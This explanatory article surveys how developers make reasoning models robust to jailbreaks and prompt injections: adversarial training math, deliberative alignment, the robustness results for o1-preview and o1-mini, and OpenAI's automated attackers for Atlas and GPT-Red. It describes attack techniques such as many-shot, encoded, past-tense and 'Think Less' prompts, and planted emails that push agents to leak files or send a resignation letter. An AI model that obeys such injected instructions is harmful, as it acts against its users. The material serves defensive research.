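# Adversarial training data and safety classifiers in the development of reasoning models

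## The claim that reasoning makes preparing for specific attacks unnecessary

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well) to write a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, both from 2024, were early examples. Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses on one request. It depends mostly on the length of the reasoning, and a developer can turn it up or down. Deliberation is any reasoning about the request itself, meaning what the user is asking for and which rules apply.

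People attack such models in two main ways. A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get help that the developer has trained the model to refuse, for instance by rewording the request or presenting it as fiction. A prompt injection is a set of instructions meant to override instructions with higher authority. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper about an automated attacker, distinguishes direct injections, which the user types, from indirect ones, which sit in third-party material such as a web page the model reads during a task. In red-teaming, people or other models try to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses.

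Developers train their models to refuse or ignore attacks, and they also place safeguards around the models. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, interviewed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, says these outer safeguards include monitors on the user's input, the chain of thought and the output, probes that read the model's internal activations, and slower checks on whole accounts. A monitor that judges a prompt or a reply, and can block it, is an input or output classifier.

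*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) reported that o1-preview and o1-mini resist many attacks better when they reason for longer, even though OpenAI had not adversarially trained them on the tested tasks. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks, usually ones that currently succeed, so that it learns to resist them. If longer reasoning protects a model against attacks it never trained on, perhaps developers can stop preparing for particular attacks. Whether that follows depends on what such preparation was meant to achieve, which is clearest in the mathematics of adversarial training.

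### The set of attacks that nobody can write down

Ordinary training looks for the model $f$ that makes the fewest or smallest mistakes on average:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\,[\,L(f(x),y)\,]$$

Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\,\Big[\max_{t\in T} L(f(t(x)),y)\Big]$$

Suppose $x$ is a request to write a threatening letter to a neighbour, and the right response $y$ is a refusal. The loss $L$ is high when the model writes the letter and low when it refuses. $T$ is the set of disguises open to the attacker, such as translating the request, setting it in a play, or spreading it over several messages, and $t(x)$ is the request in disguise $t$. The maximum is the loss under the disguise that makes the model behave worst. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over the requests and right responses in the training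 distribution $D$, and the minimum means that the developer adjusts $f$ to make this average as low as possible, so that even the worst disguise gains the attacker little.

A disguise belongs to $T$ only if it leaves the right response unchanged. If someone rewrites the request as a question about how courts punish threatening letters, refusal is no longer correct, so an answer doesn't count as a successful attack.

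The formula comes from work on image classifiers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats the inner maximum as the problem of attacking a network and the outer minimum as the problem of training a robust one. The method starts by fixing the set of allowed attacks, which is easy for images because the set can be defined by a small limit on how much each pixel may change. If the loss is then low across the whole set, no attack in the set can succeed, but this guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside it. Even with such a simply defined set, the results were uneven. Against the strongest attackers tested, the best network trained on handwritten digits still classified more than 89% of them correctly, but a separate network trained on a standard dataset of small colour photographs classified only 46% correctly.

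Language has no equivalent of the pixel limit. Zaremba and colleagues raise two objections to adversarial training. The lesser one is that it takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to search for bad cases repeatedly. The more serious one is that the developer must know $T$. Given a policy and a disguised request, someone can usually judge whether the request still asks for the forbidden thing, but nobody has an efficient way to go through all possible disguises beforehand. So developers train against the attacks they know, attackers find new ones, and developers train again, a cycle that Zaremba and colleagues compare to a game of "whack-a-mole".

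Training on part of $T$ guarantees nothing about the rest, so the argument is sound as a case against guarantees. It is weaker as a case against training on attacks at all, because a model may learn something from known attacks that helps it resist new ones. Only experiments can show how much. Wallace and colleagues write that the usual sources of attack data (human red-teamers, models prompted to attack, and attacks seen in real use) yield small collections, and that models quickly overfit to the patterns in them. But their remedy is to train a second model to search for new attacks while the first learns to resist them, so not knowing $T$ can be a reason to search it more thoroughly. Four of these researchers (Stephanie Lin, Sam Toyer, Eric Wallace and Kai Xiao) also co-wrote the January 2025 paper.

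### Replacing, reducing, strengthening

Anticipation means preparing for particular forms of attack before they turn up in use, by training on them or filtering for them. People who say that reasoning changes the need for anticipation may mean any of three things:

- Deliberation replaces anticipation: a model that reasons long enough needs none.
- Deliberation reduces the amount of anticipation needed for a given level of safety.
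- Deliberation and anticipation strengthen each other: reasoning helps most in a model that has already met something like the attack.

Let $R(c,a)$ be the robustness of a model that uses inference-time compute $c$ and whose developer has put an amount of effort $a$ into anticipating attacks. Replacement means that, for large enough $c$, $R(c,0)$ is about as good as $R(c,a)$. Reduction means that the $a$ required to reach a fixed level of $R$ falls as $c$ grows. Strengthening means that extra $c$ adds more to $R$ when $a$ is already high. Reduction and strengthening can both be true, and reduction follows almost automatically if reasoning and attack data each help at all. Replacement is a more demanding claim, and it fails if reasoning adds little robustness to a model with no preparation.

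Zaremba and colleagues write that their gains came from scaling alone, without "anticipating the set of potential attacks", but they do not claim that reasoning can replace preparation for specific attacks. They call the work preliminary and acknowledge that their models can be broken. OpenAI's own post (2025), which shares the paper's title, goes a little further and suggests that the approach could help against "even unforeseen attacks". These statements best fit the weaker claim that reasoning reduces the need for such preparation. Even that claim is an inference, because Zaremba and colleagues show that reasoning adds robustness but do not work out how much attack data a developer could then leave out.

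The paper's experiments could not have shown that reasoning makes preparing for specific attacks unnecessary, because they varied $c$ and held the models' earlier training fixed rather than removing it. The tests on harmful requests relied on the models' knowledge of OpenAI's policies from safety training. (OpenAI's deliberative alignment method teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason over them.) The paper lists four conditions for safe behaviour under attack: the model must be able to separate the parts of its context, such as data and instructions; safety rules must exist; the model must know them; and it must be able to apply them to cases unlike those in its training. The paper claims that reasoning helps with the last condition and says that its work does not concern the others.

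The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the four conditions in full in a blog post on the day of publication. He concluded that the authors were not claiming to have solved prompt injection, since models still take in instructions and data as one stream.

Other descriptions come closer to suggesting that reasoning can replace preparation for specific attacks. *Trading Test Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a summary on the DAIR.AI Academy site, presents the findings as a promising route to security "without relying on traditional adversarial training methods", though it also mentions exceptions. A researcher on OpenAI's o1 team had used stronger language in *Paradigms and Robustness*, a talk about reasoning models in general given soon after o1's release. He urged the field to look for a paradigm in which "robustness almost comes for free", and proposed reasoning as the candidate.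 He added that the models were far from perfect and that more reasoning does not settle cases where the policy is ambiguous. Neither text includes advice to stop preparing for attacks, but a hurried reader could still infer it.

Two days after OpenAI's post, Boaz Barak, one of the January paper's three lead authors, took a different tone in Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). Speaking for himself and not for his employer, he argues that no single insight will solve AI safety. He wants layers of defence, with safety work at training, at inference and in monitoring, and says nobody yet knows how to make models follow their rules reliably when an adversary supplies part of the input. In March 2026, in Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he still listed adversarial robustness among the problems not fully solved.

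The claim that preparing for specific attacks strengthens the protection from reasoning comes from outside OpenAI. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that reasoning protects a model better the more closely its training data resembles the components of the attacked input. They argue that a safety rule helps only if the model can still follow instructions on that input. If an attack prevents the model from understanding the input, the model can't apply the rule, however long it reasons. Their evidence comes mainly from models that read images, so it bears less directly on text jailbreaks. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) raise a separate problem for the claim that reasoning can replace such preparation. They found that longer reasoning made models less robust when an attacker could access the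 intermediate steps, so the benefit depends partly on how a developer deploys the model.

### Three practices under one word

Developers anticipate attacks through attack data in training, red-team collection and classifiers, and these bear on the claim in different ways.

The most direct way to prepare a model for specific attacks is to gather or generate attacks and reward the model during training for resisting them. If reasoning made such preparation unnecessary, developers should be able to drop this training first.

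Red-team collection is more ambiguous evidence against the claim, because a successful attack may end up in the training data or may serve only to measure the model or inform a decision about release. A developer convinced that reasoning replaces preparing for specific attacks would still want red-teamers, if only to check that belief. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement of its automated attacker, calls red-teaming "essential" both for finding vulnerabilities and for improving robustness, but only the second purpose counts against the claim.

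A developer can train a classifier to detect harmful subjects without anticipating any form of attack. For example, the developer of an output classifier that detects instructions for making a nerve agent has to foresee that someone will want them, but not whether the request will come in translation, in a play or over ten messages. The classifier reads the reply, and a reply useful to the attacker contains the instructions however the request was disguised. An attacker can get round this by having the model encode its answer, and a developer who trains the classifier on encoded answers is then anticipating a specific form of attack.

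In *Paradigms and Robustness*, the o1 researcher describes a similar check in which the model drafts a response and is then asked to consider whether the draft is unsafe. The check requires a notion of what is unsafe but not a list of jailbreaks. It is also a form of deliberation, so reasoning and filtering are less distinct than the usual terms suggest.

An experiment in *AttentionSwitch* (2026) indicates how well a defence can work when it is trained on harmful subjects without examples of attack forms. The defence selects and rescales attention heads, which are components inside the model, rather than using a separate classifier. One version was trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak templates or attack strings found by automated search. It rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, against 96.58% for the version trained on plain requests and both kinds of attack. Over-refusal,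 the rejection of acceptable requests, was about 10% in both. A version trained only on human-written jailbreaks rejected 98.32% of attacks, with over-refusal of 11.12%. Training on attack forms therefore raised the average rejection rate by at most two percentage points in this experiment. These averages cover a chosen set of attacks, however, and an attacker who studies the defence may do better than the average.

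### What practice can show

Even a complete list of a developer's safeguards would be indirect evidence about which of them its models need. A developer may keep a safeguard for legal reasons, to address a different threat, or out of caution, because the harm from one failure in a field such as biology could far outweigh the expense of running the safeguard for years. Barak argues in Windows on Theory that detection matters more than refusal for truly dangerous uses, because an attacker needs to succeed only once to get an answer but must succeed with every query to stay unnoticed. A classifier kept for detection would be useful even alongside a model that refused perfectly.

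Developers also choose what to publish. The o1 researcher said in his talk that he could not say much about his daily work at OpenAI, and a company has obvious reasons not to describe its attack data in detail to attackers, so silence about such data is poor evidence that a developer used none. Published comparisons that measure the effect of adding or removing a safeguard deserve more weight than statements that the safeguard exists.

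## What OpenAI's research papers trained on and left out

Two OpenAI papers from the winter of 2024–25 contain comparisons of that kind. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, December 2024) describes how OpenAI taught its safety rules to the o-series, its first family of reasoning models, and what happened when researchers left out parts of the safety data. A month later, Zaremba and colleagues kept the training the same and varied how long the models reasoned. To settle whether reasoning can replace preparation for specific attacks, researchers would have to train a reasoning model on all the usual safety data except the attacks, then give a determined attacker time to work on it. Neither group did this, though Guan and colleagues came closer.

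### Teaching a model the text of its rules

Earlier methods used safety rules mainly to label examples. People or AI models graded answers against the rules, and the model being trained had to infer the standard from the grades because it never saw the rules. Guan and colleagues wanted the model to know the rules and consult them as it reasoned.

OpenAI's rules consist of content policies and style guidelines. Each content policy covers one category, such as self-harm, extremism or illicit behaviour, and defines when the model should comply, refuse, or give a "safe completion", a careful answer for cases where a bare refusal might do harm. Each policy is 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (word fragments that models process) long, and the full policies together would not fit into the model's context window. The researchers therefore paired each training prompt with the detailed policy for its category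 and summaries of the others.

Training starts from a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, with no safety data. Suppose a user asks for help forging a disabled parking permit. The researchers give the model the request and the policy on illicit behaviour, and tell it to cite the relevant passages as it reasons. The model writes a chain of thought that quotes the rule against helping with wrongdoing, then a refusal. Another reasoning model, the judge, is given the request, the reasoning, the answer and the same policy, and scores the example several times. The researchers keep only the lowest score, because any one reading may miss a mistake, and discard the examples that score badly.

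Then the researchers delete the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the starting model on the request and the reasoning, which still quotes a rule from the policy. To reproduce that reasoning, the model has to memorize the rule. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts, and the judge, which still has the policy, scores the answers to set the reward. This time the researchers hide the chain of thought from the judge, because rewarding the reasoning directly might train the model to write reasoning that scores well but misrepresents what it is doing.

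OpenAI used the fine-tuning stage for every o-series model but added the final stage, the judge's reward, only for o1 and o3-mini. The January 2025 experiments used o1-preview and o1-mini, which had therefore learned the rules through fine-tuning without the judge's reward.

### Whether the prompts included jailbreaks

These steps work on any prompt that has a safety category, even if it isn't an attack. Whether the recipe amounts to adversarial training therefore depends on which prompts the developer uses. The prompts in this case were conversations, each with a category label and a final message from the user. Some had several turns and included messages from tools or the system. Guan and colleagues do not report where the conversations came from, how many there were, or how many were jailbreaks.

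The announcement, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), adds only that the prompts were "safety-categorized". *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a later study that passes the reasoning of stronger models to weaker ones, describes the same recipe as starting from a mixture of benign and harmful prompts. A harmful prompt need not be a jailbreak, since a plain request for a forged parking permit is harmful but contains no trick.

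To test how well the training generalised, Guan and colleagues built a filtered version of the data by removing "all safety-related non-English and encoded data". The full set therefore presumably held some encoded prompts, meaning text rewritten in a scheme such as base64, which turns ordinary writing into strings of letters and digits. Encoding a forbidden request is a familiar jailbreak. The paper opens with an example that Guan and colleagues describe as an attempt to jailbreak the model, in which a user encodes a request for advice on hiding payments from the police.

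So the safety data very probably included at least one recognised class of attack, although the encoded prompts might have been harmless exercises that the model should complete. The experiment also used a variant of o1-mini with a reduced training setup, and the released models' data may have differed.

### What the safety data contributed

Guan and colleagues measured resistance to jailbreaks mainly with StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark. They combined 60 forbidden requests with 35 jailbreak techniques, which makes 2,100 prompts, and scored each model by a measure called goodness@0.1:

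$$\text{goodness@0.1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{j\in W_i} g_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of forbidden requests, and $g_{ij}$ is the grade, from 0 for full help to 1 for none, of the model's response to request $i$ under technique $j$. $W_i$ is the tenth of the techniques that produced the lowest grades on request $i$, which is three or four of the 35. A model that refuses under 31 techniques and helps fully under the other four scores zero for the request. The measure roughly approximates the worst case in adversarial training, using 35 known techniques instead of all possible ones, which nobody can list.

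GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, scored 0.37. The reasoning models scored much higher, with o1-preview at 0.66, o3-mini at 0.75 and o1 at 0.88. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions containing alarming words (such as how to "kill" a computer process), o1 answered properly 93% of the time and GPT-4o 88%, so o1 didn't get its higher score by refusing everything.

These models differ in many ways besides whether they deliberate, so the scores can't show how much of the gain came from reasoning. The paper's appendix also reports scores from 35 trained reviewers who graded the responses by hand. They gave o1 0.92, GPT-4o 0.35, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.90. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered without a long chain of thought, so by late 2024 a developer could reach about the same resistance to these 35 techniques without a reasoning model.

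Varying o1's inference-time compute gives more direct evidence about reasoning. With more compute, o1 scored higher on StrongREJECT and complied better with the guidelines for regulated advice, such as medical or legal advice. Its results on the other tests stayed roughly flat. Guan and colleagues suggest that reasoning time matters most on hard tasks, since StrongREJECT layers several tricks in one prompt and the regulated-advice guidelines are long and complicated.

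Reasoning doesn't help a model follow a rule it has never learned, as results from Guan and colleagues show by accident. OpenAI changed its guidelines for safe completions between the releases of o1-preview and o1, so o1-preview had learned only the old ones. Measured against the new guidelines for self-harm, o1 complied in 92% of cases and o1-preview in 1%. Guan and colleagues name the change of guidelines as a key reason for the gap.

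To separate the stages of training, the researchers ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They trained four versions of the reduced o1-mini variant:

- one with no safety data at all
- one with safety data only in fine-tuning
- one with safety data only in reinforcement learning
- one with safety data in both

The version with both did much better than the version with neither on disallowed content, response style and jailbreaks, and the other two fell in between. In this setup, safety training also increased over-refusal.

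A fifth version had no safety training but received the rules in its prompt when it was tested. It appeared to behave less safely than the fully trained model, and in many cases less safely than the one with safety data only in fine-tuning. The comparison is a little unfair because space was limited and this version got only summaries of the policies. Even so, training on the rules clearly had an effect that reading them in the prompt did not. On prompts that called for a refusal, the model without safety training referred to the right policy in its chain of thought 27% of the time, compared with 75% for the trained model. On prompts that called for a safe completion, the figures were 21% and 91%.

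These results are strong evidence against the idea that reasoning can replace safety training, though hardly anyone holds that view. Because the ablation removed all the safety data together, including plain harmful requests and any attacks, it can't show what the attacks contributed.

### Leaving out encoded and foreign-language prompts

The generalisation experiment is more informative, because Guan and colleagues removed only two kinds of prompt from the training data: non-English prompts and encoded ones. They compared a model trained on this filtered data with one trained on all the data and one with no safety training. For the encoding test, they disguised each of 250 forbidden prompts with several encodings, and a model passed on a prompt only if it refused every disguised version. For the multilingual test, they translated jailbreak prompts into other languages and counted refusals.

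| Training | Encoding test | Multilingual test |
|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 0.65 ± 0.06 | 0.44 ± 0.01 |
| Safety data without encoded or non-English prompts | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.01 |
| Full safety data | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 0.68 ± 0.01 |

The filtered model did as well as the full one on both tests. This suggests that a model that had learned the rules from plain English prompts could apply them to encoded and translated ones, and that training on encoded and translated examples added no measurable benefit. The result is the most direct support in the two papers for reducing preparation, because the researchers removed attack-like data and tested whether the model did worse.

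How far this result generalizes depends on details the paper leaves out. The full set may have held only a handful of encoded prompts, in which case removing them would change little, however useful such prompts are. The filtered set may still have held many other jailbreaks in plain English, from which a model could learn to recognize tricks in general. The filtered model had also seen foreign languages and encodings in pretraining and in the non-safety parts of its later training. It could already read them and only had to apply its rules to them, which might not be possible with a truly new form of attack.

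Both safety-trained models failed to refuse nearly a third of the translated jailbreaks, whether or not the safety data included non-English examples. The attacks in both tests were also fixed in advance, so no attacker revised them after seeing the model refuse.

### Setting the attacker's effort against the model's

The January 2025 paper does include attackers who try again. Zaremba and colleagues varied the attacker's resources and the model's inference-time compute, and recorded how often the attack succeeded at each combination. The measure of resources depended on the attack. In a many-shot attack, the attacker fills the prompt with examples that repeat the wrong answer, and the resource is the length of that text. The researchers also built an automated red-teamer, a smaller reasoning model that uses each failure to revise its attack and makes up to 25 attempts. In a soft-token attack,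 the attacker directly optimises the numerical vectors that the model receives in place of words. Outsiders can't do this through a model's normal interface, so the researchers treated it as a guide to the worst case.

Most of the tasks were deliberately artificial because real safety policies contain ambiguities, and the researchers wanted tasks where nobody could dispute whether an attack had worked. The model had to add or multiply numbers, or solve harder problems from a standard mathematics benchmark, while the attacker controlled part of the prompt that the model had been told to ignore. The attacker succeeded if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

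On these tasks, reasoning helped a great deal. Longer many-shot attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. In some cases the rate rose first, because a model with very little reasoning couldn't calculate seven times the correct answer even when the attacker had persuaded it to try. More reasoning also weakened soft-token attacks on nearly all tasks, although an attacker with enough unrestricted soft tokens almost always succeeded.

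The researchers found a similar pattern for indirect prompt injection. They gave the model a factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and inserted instructions to output a particular word. More reasoning reduced the attacker's success rate to zero in most settings. A version of o1 that reads images also classified deliberately distorted pictures more accurately when it reasoned for longer, but it did better on undistorted ones too, so some of the gain may have come from better classification in general.

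In the arithmetic tasks, the prompt marked off the attacker's text and instructed the model to ignore it. The paper's sharpest declines therefore come from a setting where the model was told where the attack would be, though not what it would look like. Deployed models rarely get this information.

### Harmful requests and human attackers

Results were mixed for the kinds of requests that jailbreakers actually make. Robustness to the 35 techniques in StrongREJECT rose almost steadily with more reasoning. But when the automated red-teamer could devise any attack on the same kind of forbidden request, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Many-shot attacks on these requests succeeded less than 5% of the time, but the rate reached 25% when the researchers rephrased the requests in the past tense, and longer reasoning did not appear to help.

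Zaremba and colleagues attribute the attacker's successes to ambiguity in the requests. Many of the requests seek information with both harmful and harmless uses, and the automated red-teamer often began by removing any sign of bad intent. In the paper's example, it turned a request about hiding a dangerous plan into a general question about online privacy. OpenAI's policy allows the model to answer that question, but the grader compared the answer with the original request and counted it as a success for the attacker.

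The explanation is plausible, and it fits the definition of an attack in adversarial training, where a disguise counts only if it leaves the right response unchanged. But it doesn't make the result evidence for reasoning. The researchers do not report how many of the red-teamer's successes were innocent questions and how many were real violations, so the test provides little evidence either way about a persistent automated attacker who wants something truly forbidden. Such an attacker may also get what they want by collecting permitted answers to a series of innocent-looking questions, even if the model applies its policy perfectly to each one.

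The test with human attackers avoids the grading problem because expert judges reviewed the results. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, trying to get erotic, extremist, illicit or self-harm content that violated OpenAI's policies. They didn't know which level they faced, and the researchers randomised the order and rotated the attackers. At each level, the red-teamers worked until they had 20 successful prompts. The researchers then tried each level's successful prompts on the other four levels, which gave 80 transferred attacks per level.

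| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred attacks that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Going from the lowest level to the highest roughly doubled the attackers' work, from about 220 attempts for twenty successes at level 1 to about 450 at level 5. The improvement required no new training, and the blinding makes it hard to dismiss. But the attackers' success rate remained well above zero. The red-teamers reached their quota at every level, and even at level 5 they needed fewer than 23 attempts per success on average, which one motivated person could make in an afternoon.

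The transfer figures probably make the higher levels look somewhat better than they are. At level 5, the model was tested on prompts that had succeeded against it at lower effort, while at level 1 it was tested on prompts that had succeeded at higher effort, which may well be stronger attacks. With 80 prompts, the sampling error on each percentage is about five points, so the results for levels 3, 4 and 5 are indistinguishable.

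Outside organisations had already found o1-preview and o1-mini easy to break with automated methods that reworked requests the models at first refused. OpenAI (2024) reported the results in the models' September 2024 system card, a developer's account of a model's safety tests and safeguards at release. In these tests, o1-preview resisted the attacks 44% of the time and o1-mini 15%.

### Attacks on the reasoning itself

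If a model's robustness depends on reasoning, an attacker can try to make it reason less. Zaremba and colleagues tested this with an attack called "Think Less", which combines many-shot examples with a prompt that discourages long reasoning. It worked well on o1-mini and much less well on o1-preview, though the researchers thought other prompts might succeed against the larger model. They point out that defenders can see the attack happening and could use monitors to flag unusually short reasoning. This is sensible, but such a monitor is a safeguard against a particular form of attack.

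Attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than on a typical case, at every level of requested effort except the lowest. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, and an attacker might learn to cause them, an attack the researchers call "nerd sniping". The automated red-teamer sometimes discovered a version of this by itself, giving the model instructions that used up its effort on something irrelevant. So reasoning helps on average, when models spend their time on the right problem, which the researchers had not tried to teach these models to do.

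"Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness" covers a small collection of tasks over a limited range of compute, and it leaves open whether attackers' success would fall to zero in every setting. Outside researchers have since examined both points, and Wu and colleagues found similar gains in robustness in smaller open models as long as the reasoning stayed hidden from attackers.

### What "no adversarial training" covers

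The sentence that most encouraged the stronger reading is in the abstract of the January paper: "We perform no adversarial training for the tasks we study". The introduction extends this to "the attacks and datasets we study", and the description of the experiments limits it to "in this paper". These statements are most naturally read as describing the study, in which the researchers took existing models, varied how much they reasoned, and did no adversarial training of their own. None of them is a claim that OpenAI had kept jailbreaks out of the models' earlier safety training.

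The researchers say outright only of the many-shot attack that their models "are not trained to resist it". They would hardly have needed to say this if it were true of every attack they used. The introduction could be read more broadly, to mean that OpenAI had never trained these models against any attack in the study, but that would include StrongREJECT's 35 techniques, which a safety team could easily have known about because they came from social media and published papers.

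In the post that announced the paper, Zaremba and colleagues write that the model "is not aware of the nature of the attack" and that the improved robustness is therefore "solely due to improving inference-time compute". This fairly describes the improvement from low to high effort, since the training was the same at both. But it doesn't explain the model's robustness at low effort, which must depend partly on training, or show that a model with different training would have improved as much. McDonald and colleagues later found that extra reasoning helps more when models are already robust.

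OpenAI's publications suggest that it trained the two models to resist jailbreaks in some way, but they don't establish how. According to the September system card, the models inherited OpenAI's earlier training in refusing harmful requests, and the launch versions had additional safety training that research versions lacked. OpenAI also evaluated the models on jailbreaks, some found in ChatGPT traffic and some written by red-teamers. Human testers wrote most of their jailbreaks against earlier versions, and o1-preview resisted these better than the earlier versions had in most categories. The card is consistent with OpenAI having trained on the jailbreaks in between, or with its general safety training having improved.

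The January paper's four conditions for robustness make the dependence on earlier work plainer. Reasoning helps with one of them, applying the rules to unfamiliar cases, and even there the researchers say they have no "foolproof" solution. They compare the model to a judge who makes better decisions with more time to think, while somebody else writes the law. For the o-series, OpenAI's policy staff and the people who ran the deliberative alignment training supplied two of the other conditions, that rules exist and that the model knows them.

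The remaining condition is that the model can separate the parts of its context and tell which instructions have authority. OpenAI trained the full o1 model, released in December 2024, directly for this. Unlike o1-preview and o1-mini, o1 let businesses add their own standing instructions to every prompt, and OpenAI saw that someone might use this to bypass the model's safeguards. According to the December system card (OpenAI, 2024), the company collected examples in which system, developer and user instructions conflicted, and trained o1 to follow the instruction with higher authority.

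In one test, OpenAI instructed the models to act as a mathematics tutor without revealing answers, and a user tried to trick them into revealing one. When the instructions were in the system message, o1 resisted in 95% of cases and GPT-4o in 33%. But o1 did worse than GPT-4o when the system message told the model never to output a certain phrase and a developer message tried to trick it into doing so, resisting in 70% of cases against GPT-4o's 82%. The conflicts in the training data may not all have been attacks, but OpenAI had foreseen a particular way of subverting o1 and gathered training data for it before releasing the model, in the same month that it published deliberative alignment.

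## Developers' accounts of training reasoning models against attacks

In 2024, OpenAI trained o1 on conflicting instructions, using an attack its staff had devised. A year later, the company had trained a separate model to look for attacks and was training its products to resist the attacks that model found. OpenAI has described this work in some detail, first for prompt injection and later for jailbreaks. Google has also described training its Gemini models against prompt injection.

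Training a model against jailbreaks doesn't necessarily protect it from prompt injections, or vice versa. A direct injection can look like a jailbreak because the user types both. But when a direct injection gets an AI mathematics tutor to give away an answer, the tutor breaks a rule set by the business that runs it without giving anyone dangerous help.

### The attacker trained for ChatGPT Atlas

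ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, a model reads pages, clicks and types for the user. Anyone who can get the model to read their text, for instance by emailing the user, can therefore attempt an indirect injection. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company's automated attacker found a new class of injection, and OpenAI responded in December 2025 with a security update that included a newly adversarially trained model.

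The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to write injections that work on the browser agent. To make the agent forward a user's tax documents, for example, the attacker might draft an email and send it to a simulator. The simulator runs the agent as though it had come across the email during an ordinary task, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. If the agent noticed the instruction and ignored it, the attacker can change whatever revealed the attack and run the simulation again. It may do this several times before submitting a final attack.

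The record gives the attacker much more information than a verdict of success or failure would, and an advantage over outsiders, who don't see the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because, in a serious attack, the attacker may have to steer the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps before finding out whether the attack worked. In one published example, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI reports that the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

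OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that succeed against the current agent. The attacker thus serves as the inner maximum in the formula for adversarial training. The company can also add techniques it sees outsiders using.

The post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so it shows that OpenAI trains on attacks but not how much the training helps. The attacker in this method also reasons, and it uses more inference-time compute with each extra simulation, which complicates the idea that reasoning favours the defender. OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

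### How GPT-Red learns to attack

GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026, learns at the same time as the defenders. The researchers first build scenarios in which an injection might appear. Each scenario has a task for the defender and a threat model that defines what the attacker controls and what counts as a successful attack. In one scenario, GPT-Red may control only the body of an email. In others, it may control a web page banner, part of a local file or the output of a tool.

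GPT-Red then plays against a varied group of defender models, and reinforcement learning updates both sides. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure. A defender earns one when it resists the attack and completes its original task. If each outcome is all or nothing, which simplifies the real scoring, the rewards are:

$$r_{\text{attacker}} = V, \qquad r_{\text{defender}} = (1-V)\times C$$

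Here $V$ is 1 if the injection achieves its goal and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is 1 if the defender completes the user's task and 0 otherwise. A defender that refused to open any email would keep $V$ at 0, but it would get no reward because $C$ would also be 0. The reward therefore discourages the model from avoiding injections by failing to do the user's task.

Once the defenders learn to resist an attack, GPT-Red stops earning rewards for it and has to find another. This addresses the complaint that models overfit to small, fixed collections of attacks.

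The threat models also partly make up for the lack of a pixel limit in language. Each one defines the set of allowed attacks $T$ without listing its members, such as everything an attacker could write in the body of an email. No search can cover the whole set, so there is still no guarantee. But the researchers no longer need to know the disguises in advance, only where an attacker could put them.

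After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that users can't access its attack capabilities. OpenAI had already used weaker precursors in training every production model since GPT-5.3. It says GPT-Red's training used compute on the scale of some of its largest post-training runs (training that follows a model's initial training on text).

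To test GPT-Red on scenarios unlike those in its training, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a published prompt injection competition. GPT-Red and human red-teamers both attacked GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. The result depends on how much time and how many attempts each side had, and a more determined group of people might have done better. Still, such a wide gap suggests that a training set written by people would have missed many of GPT-5.1's weaknesses.

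GPT-Red also successfully attacked a system in daily use, an AI agent that Andon Labs had built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on, and its attack then worked on the real agent. The attack cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, made the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

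In another test, GPT-Red tried to make a coding agent leak private data in ten scenarios it had not trained on. It succeeded in more of them than a GPT-5.5 model that OpenAI had prompted to attack, and it used fewer tokens. GPT-Red's skill therefore seems to come at least partly from its special training, not just from the general ability of recent models.

### Injections and jailbreaks in GPT-5.6

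GPT-5.6 is a family of three reasoning models, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI reports that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against Sol. On the company's hardest benchmark of direct injections, Sol failed a sixth as often as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier. OpenAI also found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

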